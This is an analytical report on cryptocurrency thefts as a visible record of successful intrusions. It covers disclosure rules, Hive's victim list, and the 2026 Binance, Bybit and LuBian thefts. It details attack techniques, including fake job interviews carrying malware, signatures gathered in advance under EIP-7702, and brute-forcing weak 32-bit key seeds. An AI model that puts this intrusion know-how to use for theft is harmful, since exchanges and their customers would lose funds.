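# Cryptocurrency thefts on public blockchains as an observed record of successful intrusions

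## What a public ledger records and what breached firms can keep private

Cryptocurrency thieves steal digital coins, such as bitcoin or ether, usually from exchanges (companies that hold and trade coins for customers), programs that hold pooled funds, or private owners. The coins exist only as entries on a public blockchain, or public ledger, which is a shared, append-only record of transfers that anyone can download and check. Each theft therefore adds an entry that neither the thief nor the victim can delete.

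Other intrusions leave no comparable public record. When an intruder copies a company's documents or customer records, any evidence sits in the company's own systems, and the public learns of the theft only if the company notices and discloses it, or if someone else does. Estimates of how often intruders succeed therefore have to rely on the cases that became public. Thefts of coins offer a possible check, because outsiders can read the ledger. It is harder to say how far a theft rate measured on the ledger applies to thefts that leave no public record, such as the copying of an AI model's files, and the answer depends on exactly what the ledger records.

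### How a coin changes hands

Control over a coin depends on a private key, a secret number that authorises spending from a blockchain address. The number is too large to guess. The owner's software uses it to compute a second number, the public key, and then uses the public key to compute the address, a string of letters and digits to which other people can send coins. Someone who sees the address cannot work out the private key from it.

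A payment then goes through four steps.

1. The owner's software writes a transaction, a short message that names the coins to spend, the amount and the receiving address.
2. It uses the private key to compute a digital signature for that message. Anyone can check the signature against the public key without learning the private key, and changing a single digit of the message makes the signature fail.
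3. It sends the signed transaction out to the network, thousands of computers that each keep a copy of the ledger. They check the signature, and they check that the owner has not already spent the coins.
4. One of those computers bundles the transaction with others into a block and adds the block to the ledger. Bitcoin gains a block about every ten minutes, Ethereum about every twelve seconds. Each block contains a numerical fingerprint of the one before, so that altering an old transfer would break every block after it.

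This procedure does not check who is using the key. A thief who has copied it from an employee's laptop can produce the same signature as the owner, and the network will accept it. There is no bank to call and no general way to cancel the payment. Some thieves don't need the key because they trick the owner into signing or exploit a fault in a program that holds coins, but they still need a transaction that the network will accept. The owner has the coins until that transaction goes through, and the same transaction publicly records their move to the thief's address.

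Stealing cryptocurrency is theft by transfer, which deprives the owner of the asset. Theft by copying leaves the original in place. Documents, passwords, private keys and model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model) can all be stolen this way. The ledger doesn't record the copying of a document, or of a private key that the thief hasn't yet used.

The record has gaps even for coins. It shows the amount, time and addresses of each transfer, but a payment to a thief looks the same as a customer's withdrawal. A few currencies, such as Monero, hide addresses and amounts. Exchanges keep customers' balances in private databases, and only deposits and withdrawals appear on the public ledger, or "on-chain". An intruder who credits himself with coins in an exchange's database leaves no on-chain trace until he withdraws them.

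### Five events in a theft

People often speak of "a hack" as if it were one thing that happened on one day. It helps to separate five events.

| Event | What happens | Does the public ledger record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Someone gains access to the victim's systems or keys | No |
| Taking | The thief moves the coins, or copies the files | Yes for coins, no for copies |
| Discovery | The victim realises that a theft has happened | No |
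| Public disclosure | The victim or someone else makes the theft known | No |
| Attribution | An investigator names a culprit | No, though it shows which addresses the coins went to |

The rest of this report relies on two of the intervals between these events. Dwell time runs from an intruder's first access to the victim's discovery of it. Disclosure lag runs from the theft to the first public report. When coins are stolen, the ledger records the start of the disclosure lag, usually to within minutes, but not the start of the dwell time. In 2019, for example, thieves emptied part of the exchange Binance's hot wallet (its internet-connected store of coins for paying withdrawals). The block recorded when they took the coins but not how long they had been inside Binance's systems. When files are copied, both starting points have to come from the victim's own records, if those survive.

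Disclosure can also come before discovery. Because strangers can read the ledger, an outsider may spot a suspicious transfer of coins and publish it before the victim has noticed anything. With copied files, an outsider needs some other source, such as the thief offering the material for sale.

### Why victims stay silent

The simplest reason a breached firm does not report a data theft is that it does not know about it. Copying a file does not change it, so the only trace may be a line in an access log. Firms often delete logs after some months, or never record that kind of access. An intruder with enough control can also erase the line.

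Victims who do know they were breached have reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure damages a firm's reputation and can prompt action against it by customers and regulators. Axios' *Codebook* (2023) reported that ransomware victims worried about litigation and about attackers leaking sensitive information. Executives can also be personally liable. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?*, an article for IBM, recounts the case of Joe Sullivan, the security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber, who tried to conceal a 2016 breach while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier one. Uber made the breach public in November 2017, about a year after it happened. In October 2022 a jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of failing to report a felony, and he received three years' probation. The conviction should encourage reporting because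 it punishes concealment, but the IBM consultants whom Austin interviewed also thought that personal liability, together with the short time for investigation, makes executives hesitate over what to file.

Employees can also keep an incident from the leaders who would have to decide whether to disclose it. Austin cites a poll of 200 cybersecurity professionals in which 48% said they had kept at least one material incident from their own leadership within the year. The poll deserves little weight because it comes from VikingCloud, which sells security services, and because the same article says 86% held back more than one breach, which makes sense only as a share of the 48%. It is still plausible that employees withhold incidents, and a disclosure law aimed at the company's board would not catch this.

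Investigators also have reasons to keep intrusions secret. An intelligence agency that learns of an intrusion by watching the intruders may classify what it knows, because publishing the case would alert them to the surveillance. Police also withhold information, but for shorter periods.

Finally, the law often does not require firms to disclose a theft. A firm can lawfully keep a theft private if the loss is below the reporting threshold or the firm is outside the law's scope.

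### The US securities rule

The best-known US duty of this kind comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell securities to the public. Since 18 December 2023, those companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for major events between regular reports. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. According to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents*, a company that lacks some of this information when it files must amend the form within four business days of obtaining it.

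The deadline of four business days is less strict than it looks. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies* points out that the clock starts when the company decides the incident is material, which may be later than the day it discovers the incident. The form's wording, which PLI (a legal-education body) reproduces, leaves that decision to the company by covering an incident "determined by the registrant to be material". The company may not delay the decision unreasonably, and it cannot always wait for a full damage assessment. Gerding (2024), then head of the SEC division that handles company filings, stated that some incidents are so significant that a company should file before it knows the impact, and amend later. Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* also mentions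 a provision for delay, which applies where the Attorney General finds that disclosure would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

Filings have been few. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by February 2025, about fourteen months after it took effect. In early 2024 a number of those filings stated that the incident had no material effect, although the item is meant for material incidents. In May 2024 the SEC made clear that Item 1.05 was for mandatory filings only, and companies began to report lesser incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for other events. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), which starts its tally in April 2024, lists 41 companies, 15 under the mandatory item and 26 under the voluntary one. That is under one percent, in about ten months, of the roughly 4,700 exchange-listed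 companies that A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) mentions. The count alone doesn't show whether serious intrusions are rare at listed companies, or companies miss many of them, or companies judge many of them immaterial. A company has more room than most to judge an intrusion immaterial when the intruder copied trade secrets but caused no outage or lost sales.

The rule may not last. The SEC has had a joint petition to rescind Item 1.05 since at least May 2025, when a bank's chief executive submitted one of the *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for views on reforming the cybersecurity disclosures in Regulation S-K, the main body of rules on what companies disclose outside their accounts. The American Bankers Association and four other associations responded in April by asking for repeal or, failing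 that, protection from lawsuits over what companies disclose, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). They argue in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that the older rules, with Item 8.01 and the regular reports, already deal adequately with material incidents. In November 2026 A&O Shearman described a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K as still in progress. The SEC does not appear to have proposed repealing Item 1.05 so far, so companies must still follow it.

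A broader reporting duty is on its way that would give the government more information but might make little difference to an outside researcher counting public cases. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would make companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and will probably exempt most small businesses, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Most importantly, the reports go to a federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which does not publish them case by case.

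### Hive: a gang's own list of victims

Measuring how many victims keep a breach private requires a list of victims compiled without relying on their reports. Such lists are rare, but the FBI obtained one when it broke into the systems of Hive, a criminal group that used malicious software (ransomware) to encrypt victims' files and demanded payment for the key.

The FBI had been inside Hive's networks since late July 2022, and the Justice Department (2023) announced the operation on 26 January 2023. According to The Record's *We hacked the hackers* (2023), agents had access to the control panel Hive's operators used to run their attacks and could see who the victims were. They gave decryption keys to more than 300 organisations then under attack and to over 1,000 earlier victims. Hive had hit about 1,500 victims in more than 80 countries since June 2021. The FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*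 states that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement.

The figure is rough. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) calls it an estimate for the seven months of the operation, while Kochman (2023), in *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*, applies it to Hive's victims worldwide. If it holds for all 1,500 victims, about 300 reported the attack and 1,200 did not. The FBI may also have missed reports that victims made to police elsewhere. Hive was one gang that often attacked schools and hospitals, so the percentage may not hold for banks or software companies.

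The 80% figure is useful because ransomware victims know they have been attacked. A hospital hit by ransomware cannot open its patient files and sees a ransom demand on its screens. Nearly all of the 80% must therefore come from victims who knew about the attack and did not go to the police. Victims of a thief who quietly copies files and sends no demand would have the same reasons for silence, and many would also never find out about the theft.

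### True rate, detection probability, observed rate

Three definitions keep these matters apart. The true rate, written λ (lambda), is the number of successful thefts per firm per year, whether or not anyone learns of them. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a successful theft becomes publicly known within the period studied. The observed rate is the number of publicly known thefts per firm per year, and on average

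observed rate = d × λ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.05 for a group of 1,000 firms. Thieves then succeed about 50 times in a year. If the victims notice half of these thefts, or 25, and 40% of those become public, newspapers report 10. So d is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the observed rate is 10 per 1,000 firms, or 0.01. A researcher who relies only on newspapers would also see 10 cases if λ were 0.01 and every theft became public.

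A theft counts as detected here only if it enters the observed record before the study closes. A theft that the victim discovers but tells nobody about is therefore undetected, as is a 2024 theft that comes to light in 2027 if the study closed in 2025. The Hive percentage doesn't measure d. Reports to the police can stay confidential, which would put d below 20%, and gangs like Hive publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, which would raise it.

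The ledger records every theft, but that alone does not make d equal to one for coins, because someone still has to recognise the transfer as a theft and say so publicly.

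## Binance and Bybit: thefts seen within minutes, intrusions found afterwards

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in coins from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It is probably the largest cryptocurrency theft so far, more than four times the previous record, the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. A stranger posted a warning 27 minutes after the first coins left. Binance took another five days to explain how the thieves had got in, and its account starts with events in June.

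The Binance theft is easiest to follow as two timelines, a public one that starts with the first transfer and a hidden one that starts when the thieves first got into the exchange's systems.

### The public clock

Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) gives a timeline based on the work of TRM Labs and Elliptic, two firms that trace coins for exchanges and police. It begins at 20:05 UTC on the XRP Ledger, a smaller blockchain, where five Binance wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million, to a single address within four minutes. The thefts spread to Solana, another blockchain, shortly after 20:10. At 20:20 Binance's Bitcoin hot wallet sent out 18,270 bitcoins. At 20:24 a single transaction on Ethereum emptied a hot wallet of 167,464 ether and 63 other kinds of coin, together worth about $2.5 billion. That ended the main phase, which lasted about 20 minutes.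 A second, much smaller wave of thefts took place on the Avalanche and Polygon blockchains around 23:05.

The times at which people noticed come mostly from a Wall Street Journal account, which Mint republished as *Behind the scenes of crypto’s biggest nightmare*. It puts the first alarm inside Binance at 4:20 p.m. in New York (20:20 UTC). It also gives the time as 11:20 p.m. in Abu Dhabi, but that would be 19:20 UTC, three quarters of an hour before any coins moved, so the New York time must be right.

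| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 Oct, 20:05 | First coins leave Binance | 0 |
| 20:20 | Binance's security team notices | 15 minutes |
| 20:32 | First public warning, from an outsider | 27 minutes |
| About 21:05 | First freezes of stolen coins | About 1 hour |
| 21:15 | Binance's founder says it looks like a hack | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 23:56 | Last unauthorised transfer | 3 hours 51 minutes |
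| 30 Oct, 02:25 | Binance puts the loss at $6.3 billion | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 31 Oct | FBI blames North Korea | 2 days |

The outsider was an analyst who posts on the social network X as "Spreek". He suspected a theft because billions of dollars were arriving at an address that wasn't on any of the lists analysts keep of the big exchanges' addresses. The Block's *Binance investigating hack as suspicious outflows reach up to $5.8 billion* (2026) reports that he had flagged about $3.55 billion going into one such wallet. He couldn't be certain, because exchanges sometimes move very large sums between their own wallets, and a new Binance wallet would have looked much the same at first. He called it "Unconfirmed, but possibly massive binance hack" in his post.

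Other signs soon made an innocent explanation unlikely. Zach Witkoff, who runs the crypto company World Liberty Financial, got a call from his chief technology officer at 20:45. He noticed that the thieves had received money through Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that pools many people's coins to hide their origin. An exchange has no obvious reason to fund a new wallet that way.

The disclosure lag was therefore 27 minutes, or 70 minutes if disclosure requires confirmation from someone close to the company. That confirmation came from the founder, Changpeng Zhao, who posted that it did look like a hack. Zhao owns most of Binance but says he no longer manages it. Sources disagree about when the company made its own first statement. The Journal reports that it came at around 21:45, about half an hour after Zhao's post. But Freedom Bunker's *Binance Investigates Possible Hack After Billions Transferred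 Out* (2026) relays an edit history that shows Binance revising the statement at 21:24 and 21:29. In that history, the first version said Binance had "not confirmed any impact to user funds", and the last said that user funds were completely safe. Either way, the company admitted to a "potential security issue" within about 100 minutes and gave a figure for the loss after more than six hours.

Even 100 minutes is fast compared with the average. Global Ledger (2026), a firm that sells tracing software, found that in the second half of 2025 thieves were on average about 11 hours ahead of the first public report, down from about 23 hours in the first half. One theft that goes unreported for weeks can raise such an average by hours, even if analysts spot dozens of others within minutes. The average also leaves out thefts that nobody has reported yet.

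It is hard to say how much of Binance's speed in disclosing the theft was voluntary. According to the Journal's account, Binance and Zhao spoke when the outcry on social media had grown too loud to ignore. Binance also had to stop withdrawals, which its customers would have noticed without checking the ledger. A theft this large from the industry's best-known wallets is close to the easiest possible case for outsiders to detect.

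### Why watching did not stop the transfers

Binance's security team noticed the theft while it was happening. About 100 employees joined a crisis call within minutes, and they watched the total pass $6 billion by 20:40. By then the thieves had taken almost everything they would take. Transfers on most blockchains are final within seconds or minutes, which is too fast for people to convene, agree and act.

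Transfers continued until 23:56, long after Binance had suspended withdrawals, because the thieves used EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum gained in May 2025. It lets the owner of an ordinary wallet hand control of the wallet to a program stored on the blockchain. The thieves used it in three steps.

1. Around 16:00 UTC they put a program on the Ethereum blockchain that empties any wallet under its control. It accepted commands only from them.
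2. At 20:20:59 they submitted 50 authorisations that handed a Binance hot wallet to this program, each signed with the wallet's own key. An authorisation works only if it carries the current value of the wallet's transaction counter. The wallet was so busy that the thieves could not predict the value, so they brought signatures for 50 consecutive ones. One matched, and the network discarded the other 49.
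3. From 20:24 they told the program to send them whatever the wallet held.

The signature in the second step does not specify an amount or a recipient, and the permission lasts until the owner replaces it. The thieves could therefore take new deposits without another signature, and did so at 20:41, 21:04, 22:39 and 23:56, among other times. Suspending withdrawals did not stop these transfers because they did not pass through Binance's withdrawal system. Binance revoked the permission at 00:10. iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that Binance first had to build a procedure for revoking it.

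According to TRM, the thieves drained every chain other than Ethereum with ordinary signed transfers, so the permission does not explain the thefts on Avalanche and Polygon at 23:05. Either the thieves could still get Binance's systems to sign transfers three hours into the emergency, or they had collected the signatures earlier and kept them. The public reports don't show which.

Watching the ledger did help afterwards. Some of the stolen coins were stablecoins, whose value follows the dollar and whose issuers can freeze them at any address. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, began freezing the stolen coins about an hour after the first transfer. By then the thieves had exchanged about $786 million in stablecoins for coins that nobody can freeze. Elliptic found that the thieves accepted prices 12 to 26% worse than the market's in some of these trades, presumably because they expected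 the freezes. They also borrowed 19,762 ether (about $44 million) from Aave, an automated lending service, using 59.9 million of Tether's coins as security. Freezing those coins would then have affected Aave instead of the thieves, who had the ether.

Binance counted about $2.85 billion as frozen or intercepted, 45% of the total. TRM estimated that another $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze, according to Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. Tracers have followed much of that money but have not been able to take it back. UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* reports that on 20 November about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. By then, at least $247 million had gone through CoinJoin, which combines several people's bitcoin payments into one to make it harder to tell whose coins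 went where. A court in Abu Dhabi has issued a worldwide freezing order, which binds exchanges but can't prevent transfers from wallets whose keys the thieves hold.

### One ledger, several totals

The first night's estimates of the loss ranged from $3.3 billion to $5.9 billion, even though everyone making them could read the same entries. Later estimates are within about 1.5% of each other.

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
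|---|---|---|
| Blockaid, first night | $3.3 billion | Ethereum, Arbitrum and Avalanche |
| Decrypt, first night | $5.57 billion | Ethereum, Bitcoin and Tron |
| Chainalysis, first estimate | $5.91 billion | Chains not listed |
| Binance, final | $6.34 billion | Assets "affected" |
| TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | Ten chains |
| Chainalysis, later estimate | $6.4 billion | Chains not listed |
| Elliptic | $6.43 billion | Eleven chains |

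Most of the difference comes from which chains each tally covers. Each chain has its own ledger, so a full count has to include all of them. TRM's total is about $0.78 billion higher than the tally that the news site Decrypt made on the first night, as relayed by Freedom Bunker. According to TRM's breakdown, about $0.47 billion of that difference left on seven chains that Decrypt did not count, mainly the XRP Ledger and Solana.

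Another $0.28 billion of the difference comes from Ethereum, where Decrypt counted $3.51 billion and TRM $3.79 billion, probably because they included different transfers. The large sweep at 20:24 took $2.5 billion, a second Binance wallet lost $823 million in Circle's stablecoin, and a third sent $174 million directly to the thieves. Those three total about $3.5 billion, close to Decrypt's figure. TRM's higher total presumably includes the later sweeps and some smaller losses. Anyone counting a transfer must first decide that the sending wallet belonged to Binance and the receiving wallet to the thieves, because the ledger doesn't record who owns a wallet.

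Decrypt and TRM both counted exactly 18,270 bitcoins, but Decrypt valued them at $1.44 billion and TRM at $1.47 billion. The price of bitcoin fell as news of the theft spread, so the valuation depends on which minute's price an analyst uses. TRM and Elliptic both used prices at the time of the theft, but their totals still differ by $70 million. Elliptic's extra chain may account for some of this.

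Chainalysis, the third large tracing firm, raised its estimate within about a day from $5.912 billion at the time of theft, according to Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026), to $6.4 billion, according to CoinGape's *Binance Hack Update* (2026). The first figure is almost the same as TRM's sum for Ethereum, Bitcoin and Tron ($5.89 billion), so Chainalysis may not have reached the smaller chains yet. Continued theft explains little of the increase, since the second wave added only about $38 million.

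Estimates of how much of the stolen money remains are less certain than estimates of how much was taken. In early November Elliptic counted $2.85 billion frozen and $3.11 billion in addresses linked to the theft, which leaves $470 million of its total unexplained. The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) suggests that price changes, cashing out or both explain the gap. The thieves' bad trades must also have contributed to it. They exchanged 434 million of Tether's coins for ether at 12 to 26% worse than the market rate, which would have cost them roughly $50 million to $110 million.

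The differences between these totals matter little for a count of thefts, because each total describes one theft on one evening. They matter more for studies that count only thefts above some threshold, since an early estimate could cause a smaller theft to be wrongly included or excluded.

### What outsiders inferred about the cause and the culprit

TRM concluded from the pattern of transfers that Binance's signing system, which checks withdrawal requests and then signs them, had itself been signing for the thieves. Within the same few minutes as the Ethereum theft, the thieves sent ordinary, correctly signed transfers from wallets on nine other chains. If they had drained only the Ethereum wallet, they could have done it by tricking someone at Binance into signing one bad authorisation. Elliptic's data support TRM's conclusion, because one of the drained Ethereum wallets had its own separate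 key.

The ledger could not show more than this, because a valid signature does not show who asked for it. Yaffe-Bellany (2026), in *How Binance’s $6.3 billion hack went down across the world*, describes analysts at Chainalysis working through the night on the transactions. Three days after the theft, he wrote that it was still unclear how the thieves had got past Binance's defences.

TRM and Chainalysis were quicker to name a culprit, blaming TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, within a day. Their public evidence was partly that the theft resembled earlier ones. TRM cited three features it had also seen in the April 2026 theft from Kelp DAO, a crypto investment service: small payments from Tornado Cash, preparation well ahead of time, and signatures collected in advance and then used in one burst. An independent investigator known as ZachXBT found a more direct link. Coins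 stolen from Binance were at the same address as coins from a $388 million theft a few weeks earlier from Bitget, another exchange.

Shared addresses are decent evidence that the same people handled both sets of coins. They are weaker evidence about who broke in, because two groups of thieves could use the same launderer. The link implicates North Korea only if investigators were right about the earlier theft. TRM also noted that the initial laundering differed from that after the Bybit theft. It said it also relied on intelligence from outside the blockchain, which readers cannot check.

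The FBI also attributed the Binance theft to North Korea on 31 October. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) describes an alert asking crypto businesses to block 628 addresses. The Block's *North Korean hackers launder $242 million of Binance loot via Tron* (2026) reports that the alert did not disclose the evidence for the attribution. It also listed no addresses on Tron, where the thieves had taken about $628 million. President Trump told reporters the same day, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). On 2 November the North Korean leader's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

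North Korea would deny the theft whether or not it was responsible, so its denial tells us little. The agreement between three tracing firms and the FBI is stronger evidence, though they share data and may not have reached their conclusions independently. North Korea seems very likely to be responsible, but no one could have established this from the ledger alone.

### The hidden clock

Binance published a preliminary report on 3 November. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the report describes a campaign that lasted for months.

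In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software, while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September they approached another engineer through a genuine recruitment site. He had two interviews for a job that didn't exist, and the second required him to download a coding assignment containing malware onto his work computer. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Binance admitting that its security tools did not detect the malware at the time.

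On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet engineers' machines. One of those engineers had permission to start new programs inside Binance's infrastructure. On 29 October the attackers used this permission to run the program that began the theft.

| Start of the interval | Time before the theft | Did anyone notice at the time? |
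|---|---|---|
| June: tampered download | 17 to 21 weeks | Yes, Binance |
| September: fake job interview | 4 to 8 weeks | No |
| 20 October: wallet engineers' machines | 9 days | Apparently not |
| 28 October: first payments to the thieves' new wallet | At least 36 hours | No |

The September compromise gives the best estimate of the dwell time. The thieves seem to have had access from then until Binance noticed the transfers on 29 October, which is 29 to 58 days depending on the day in September. Counting from June would be a mistake if Binance did shut the attackers out by replacing the computer, because they then kept only information. Counting from 20 October gives the much shorter time they had near the wallets. Estimates of "access before the theft" can therefore vary by a factor of ten or more for a single case, so comparisons between thefts are useful only if they all start from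 the same kind of event.

Even the shortest September estimate is about 1,500 times as long as the 27 minutes that the public needed to learn of the theft.

These dates deserve some caution because they come from the victim's preliminary report, and Binance's account had already changed twice. On 30 October it suspected a single engineer's laptop, and later that day it announced further points of breach (IBTimes UK, *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack May Have Started With One Engineer's Laptop*, 2026). Binance also has an interest in presenting its attackers as exceptionally sophisticated. But the report includes facts that a company would rather not publish, such as a warning in June that did not prevent the theft and malicious software that its tools missed. Binance has promised a review by outside security firms. The review is more likely to lengthen the dwell time than shorten it, because it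 may find an earlier way in that the attackers hid.

Attackers got into an engineer's computer at Binance, the world's largest exchange, in June, and the company caught them. This compromise is the most instructive part for counting intrusions, because the public appears to have learned of it only when Binance had to explain a theft four months later. Binance also says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, and none of these left an entry on any blockchain.

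The one trace on the ledger before the theft was a new wallet, which from 28 October received three payments of 0.1 ether (a few hundred dollars each) through Tornado Cash. On the day of the theft, its owners tested an early version of their program on two wallets, then rehearsed the final version on a third about four hours before using it on Binance. All of this was public, but thousands of people test programs on Ethereum and nothing in the reported tests pointed to Binance, so analysts could connect them with the theft only afterwards. The payments began only about a day and a half before the theft, when the attackers had already been inside for at least four weeks.

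### Bybit: access through a supplier

The theft from Bybit on 21 February 2025 followed a similar course. The thieves took about $1.46 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026). Other estimates are $1.4 billion (OpenZeppelin, 2026) and $1.5 billion. The estimates are close because all the coins left on one chain, Ethereum, in a handful of transfers, so analysts could differ only over prices and rounding.

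Bybit kept these coins in cold storage, which is meant to be safer than a hot wallet because several people have to approve each transfer. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer. The thieves had altered the web page used to check it, and the transaction he and his colleagues signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Coins began to leave at about 14:15 UTC. Within an hour and a half, outsiders had flagged the transfers and Zhou had publicly confirmed the theft. Elliptic was among the first to blame North Korea, and the FBI did so five days after the theft.

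The web page belonged to Safe, the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. Safe and the security firm Mandiant later traced the intrusion to the laptop of a Safe developer, which the attackers had compromised on 4 February. The attackers used the developer's access to plant their code in the page on 19 February, two days before Bybit's staff signed. They therefore had access for 17 days before the theft, all but the end of it at Safe, so Bybit could have searched its own systems throughout and found nothing wrong.

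Safe published the date in March, about two weeks after the theft. Binance took five days to publish its own. In both cases investigators searched the engineers' computers because a large sum had visibly gone, and they knew to the minute when. If the attackers had copied source code or customer records from those computers and taken no coins, nobody outside would have seen a transfer, and the companies might not have started looking.

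## LuBian, Mt. Gox and Ronin: recorded thefts that nobody recognised in time

An outsider spotted the Binance theft within half an hour, but other thefts have been on public ledgers for days or years before anyone recognised them. A theft is recorded once the transfer is on the ledger, which usually takes minutes, but it is recognised only when somebody publicly identifies that transfer as a theft. Recognition came late for the thefts from the mining pool LuBian, the exchange Mt. Gox and the game network Ronin.

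### LuBian: a mining pool emptied in two hours

A mining pool combines many computers that compete to add blocks to the Bitcoin ledger, and it earns new bitcoins for each block it adds. LuBian was a pool with machines in China and Iran, and in May 2020 it supplied almost 6% of the network's computing power. On 28 December 2020 more than 90% of its bitcoins left its addresses. LuBian made no announcement. In February 2021 it shut down without explanation, according to ForkLog. Observers at the time attributed the shutdown to pressure from regulators in China and Iran, according to Baird's *Arkham links $3.5bn Bitcoin theft to quiet exit of Chinese mining giant*.

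Arkham, a firm that matches blockchain addresses to their owners, was the first to report the LuBian theft publicly, on 2 August 2025. Arkham (2025) put the loss at 127,426 bitcoins, worth $3.5 billion when they were stolen and about $14.5 billion when the report came out. At prices at the time of theft, LuBian rather than Bybit is the largest known theft before Binance.

The pattern of the transfers is the weakest part of the evidence of theft. The wallets emptied within about two hours and every transfer carried the same fee, according to *LuBian Mining Pool Hacked and Stolen Large Amount of Bitcoin Incident* (2025), a report by the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a Chinese state agency. CryptoSlate's *No credible evidence US government hacked Chinese Bitcoin wallets* gives the fee as 75,000 satoshis (0.00075 bitcoin, then about $20). A program almost certainly sent the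 transfers, because people paying by hand don't choose the same fee hundreds of times, but an owner moving all his coins in a hurry would use a program too.

LuBian's private keys were also easy to guess. Its software generated them by feeding a random number, the seed, into the Mersenne Twister, a random-number generator that is adequate for simulations but unsafe for keys. A proper key comes from 256 random binary digits, but LuBian's seeds had only 32, which allow about 4.3 billion possibilities. A thief could try every seed, compute the resulting key and address, and check the public ledger for coins at that address. The Chinese agency estimates that this takes a little over an hour at a million keys per second. Christian Reitter of Milk Sad, a group that researches weak wallets, estimates a few days on a gaming computer, which is more realistic because this kind of wallet software deliberately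 slows each conversion from seed to key.

A thief could have used the weakness to take the coins, but its existence doesn't prove a theft, because an owner who had discovered it would also have had a strong reason to empty the wallets.

In April 2024, more than a year before Arkham's report, Reitter (2024) described in *Update #7* how about 50,700 bitcoins had left a handful of wallets with weak keys on 28 December 2020. He connected the wallets to LuBian because the pool had written "lubian.com" into the blocks it mined. He thought the withdrawal was clearly suspicious but could not tell whether it was a theft. Bitcoin's price had reached record heights that month and mining payments to the wallets had stopped at the same time, so the owners might have sold their coins or their business. He also noted that the confirmed thefts from wallets with this kind of fault had come years later.

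Reitter's account does not mention a set of messages that settle the question, or nearly do. Bitcoin allows a sender to attach a short text to a payment. After the coins had gone, someone used LuBian's addresses to send 1,516 payments with messages asking for the coins back to the addresses that had received the coins. The Chinese agency dates the messages to early 2021 and July 2022. One of them, addressed "To the whitehat who is saving our asset" (a white hat is a hacker who breaks in with good intentions), offers a reward.

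Because the keys were weak, a prankster could have guessed them and written the messages. Arkham thinks this unlikely because the messages cost 1.4 bitcoins in total, worth tens of thousands of dollars, which a prankster with the keys could have kept. LuBian's representatives have since said in court that hackers took the coins in December 2020. They have an interest in saying this because they want the coins back, but the first messages were sent more than four years before the court case. The owner very likely did not consent to the transfer.

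The messages were also public, in plain text, from early 2021, yet for more than four years nobody seems to have read and reported them. Millions of bitcoin payments carry attached data, most of it meaningless to a human reader.

The total stolen still depends on which transfers are attributed to the thief, because LuBian moved coins out of the same wallets in the same week. CryptoSlate cites a later Milk Sad tally of about 136,951 bitcoins that began to leave LuBian's wallets on 28 December, some 9,500 more than Arkham's figure. The higher tally may include some of the 11,886 bitcoins that the thief had missed and LuBian moved to new wallets on 31 December.

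### The United States turns out to have the coins

In October 2025 the US government revealed that it had 127,271 bitcoins, within about 0.1% of Arkham's count. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* announced charges of fraud and money laundering against Chen Zhi, the founder of a Cambodian conglomerate. Prosecutors say he forced trafficked workers to run online scams and laundered the profits, partly through bitcoin mining. He denies the charges. The government also filed a civil forfeiture case against the bitcoins themselves, seeking ownership of them as property connected with a crime.

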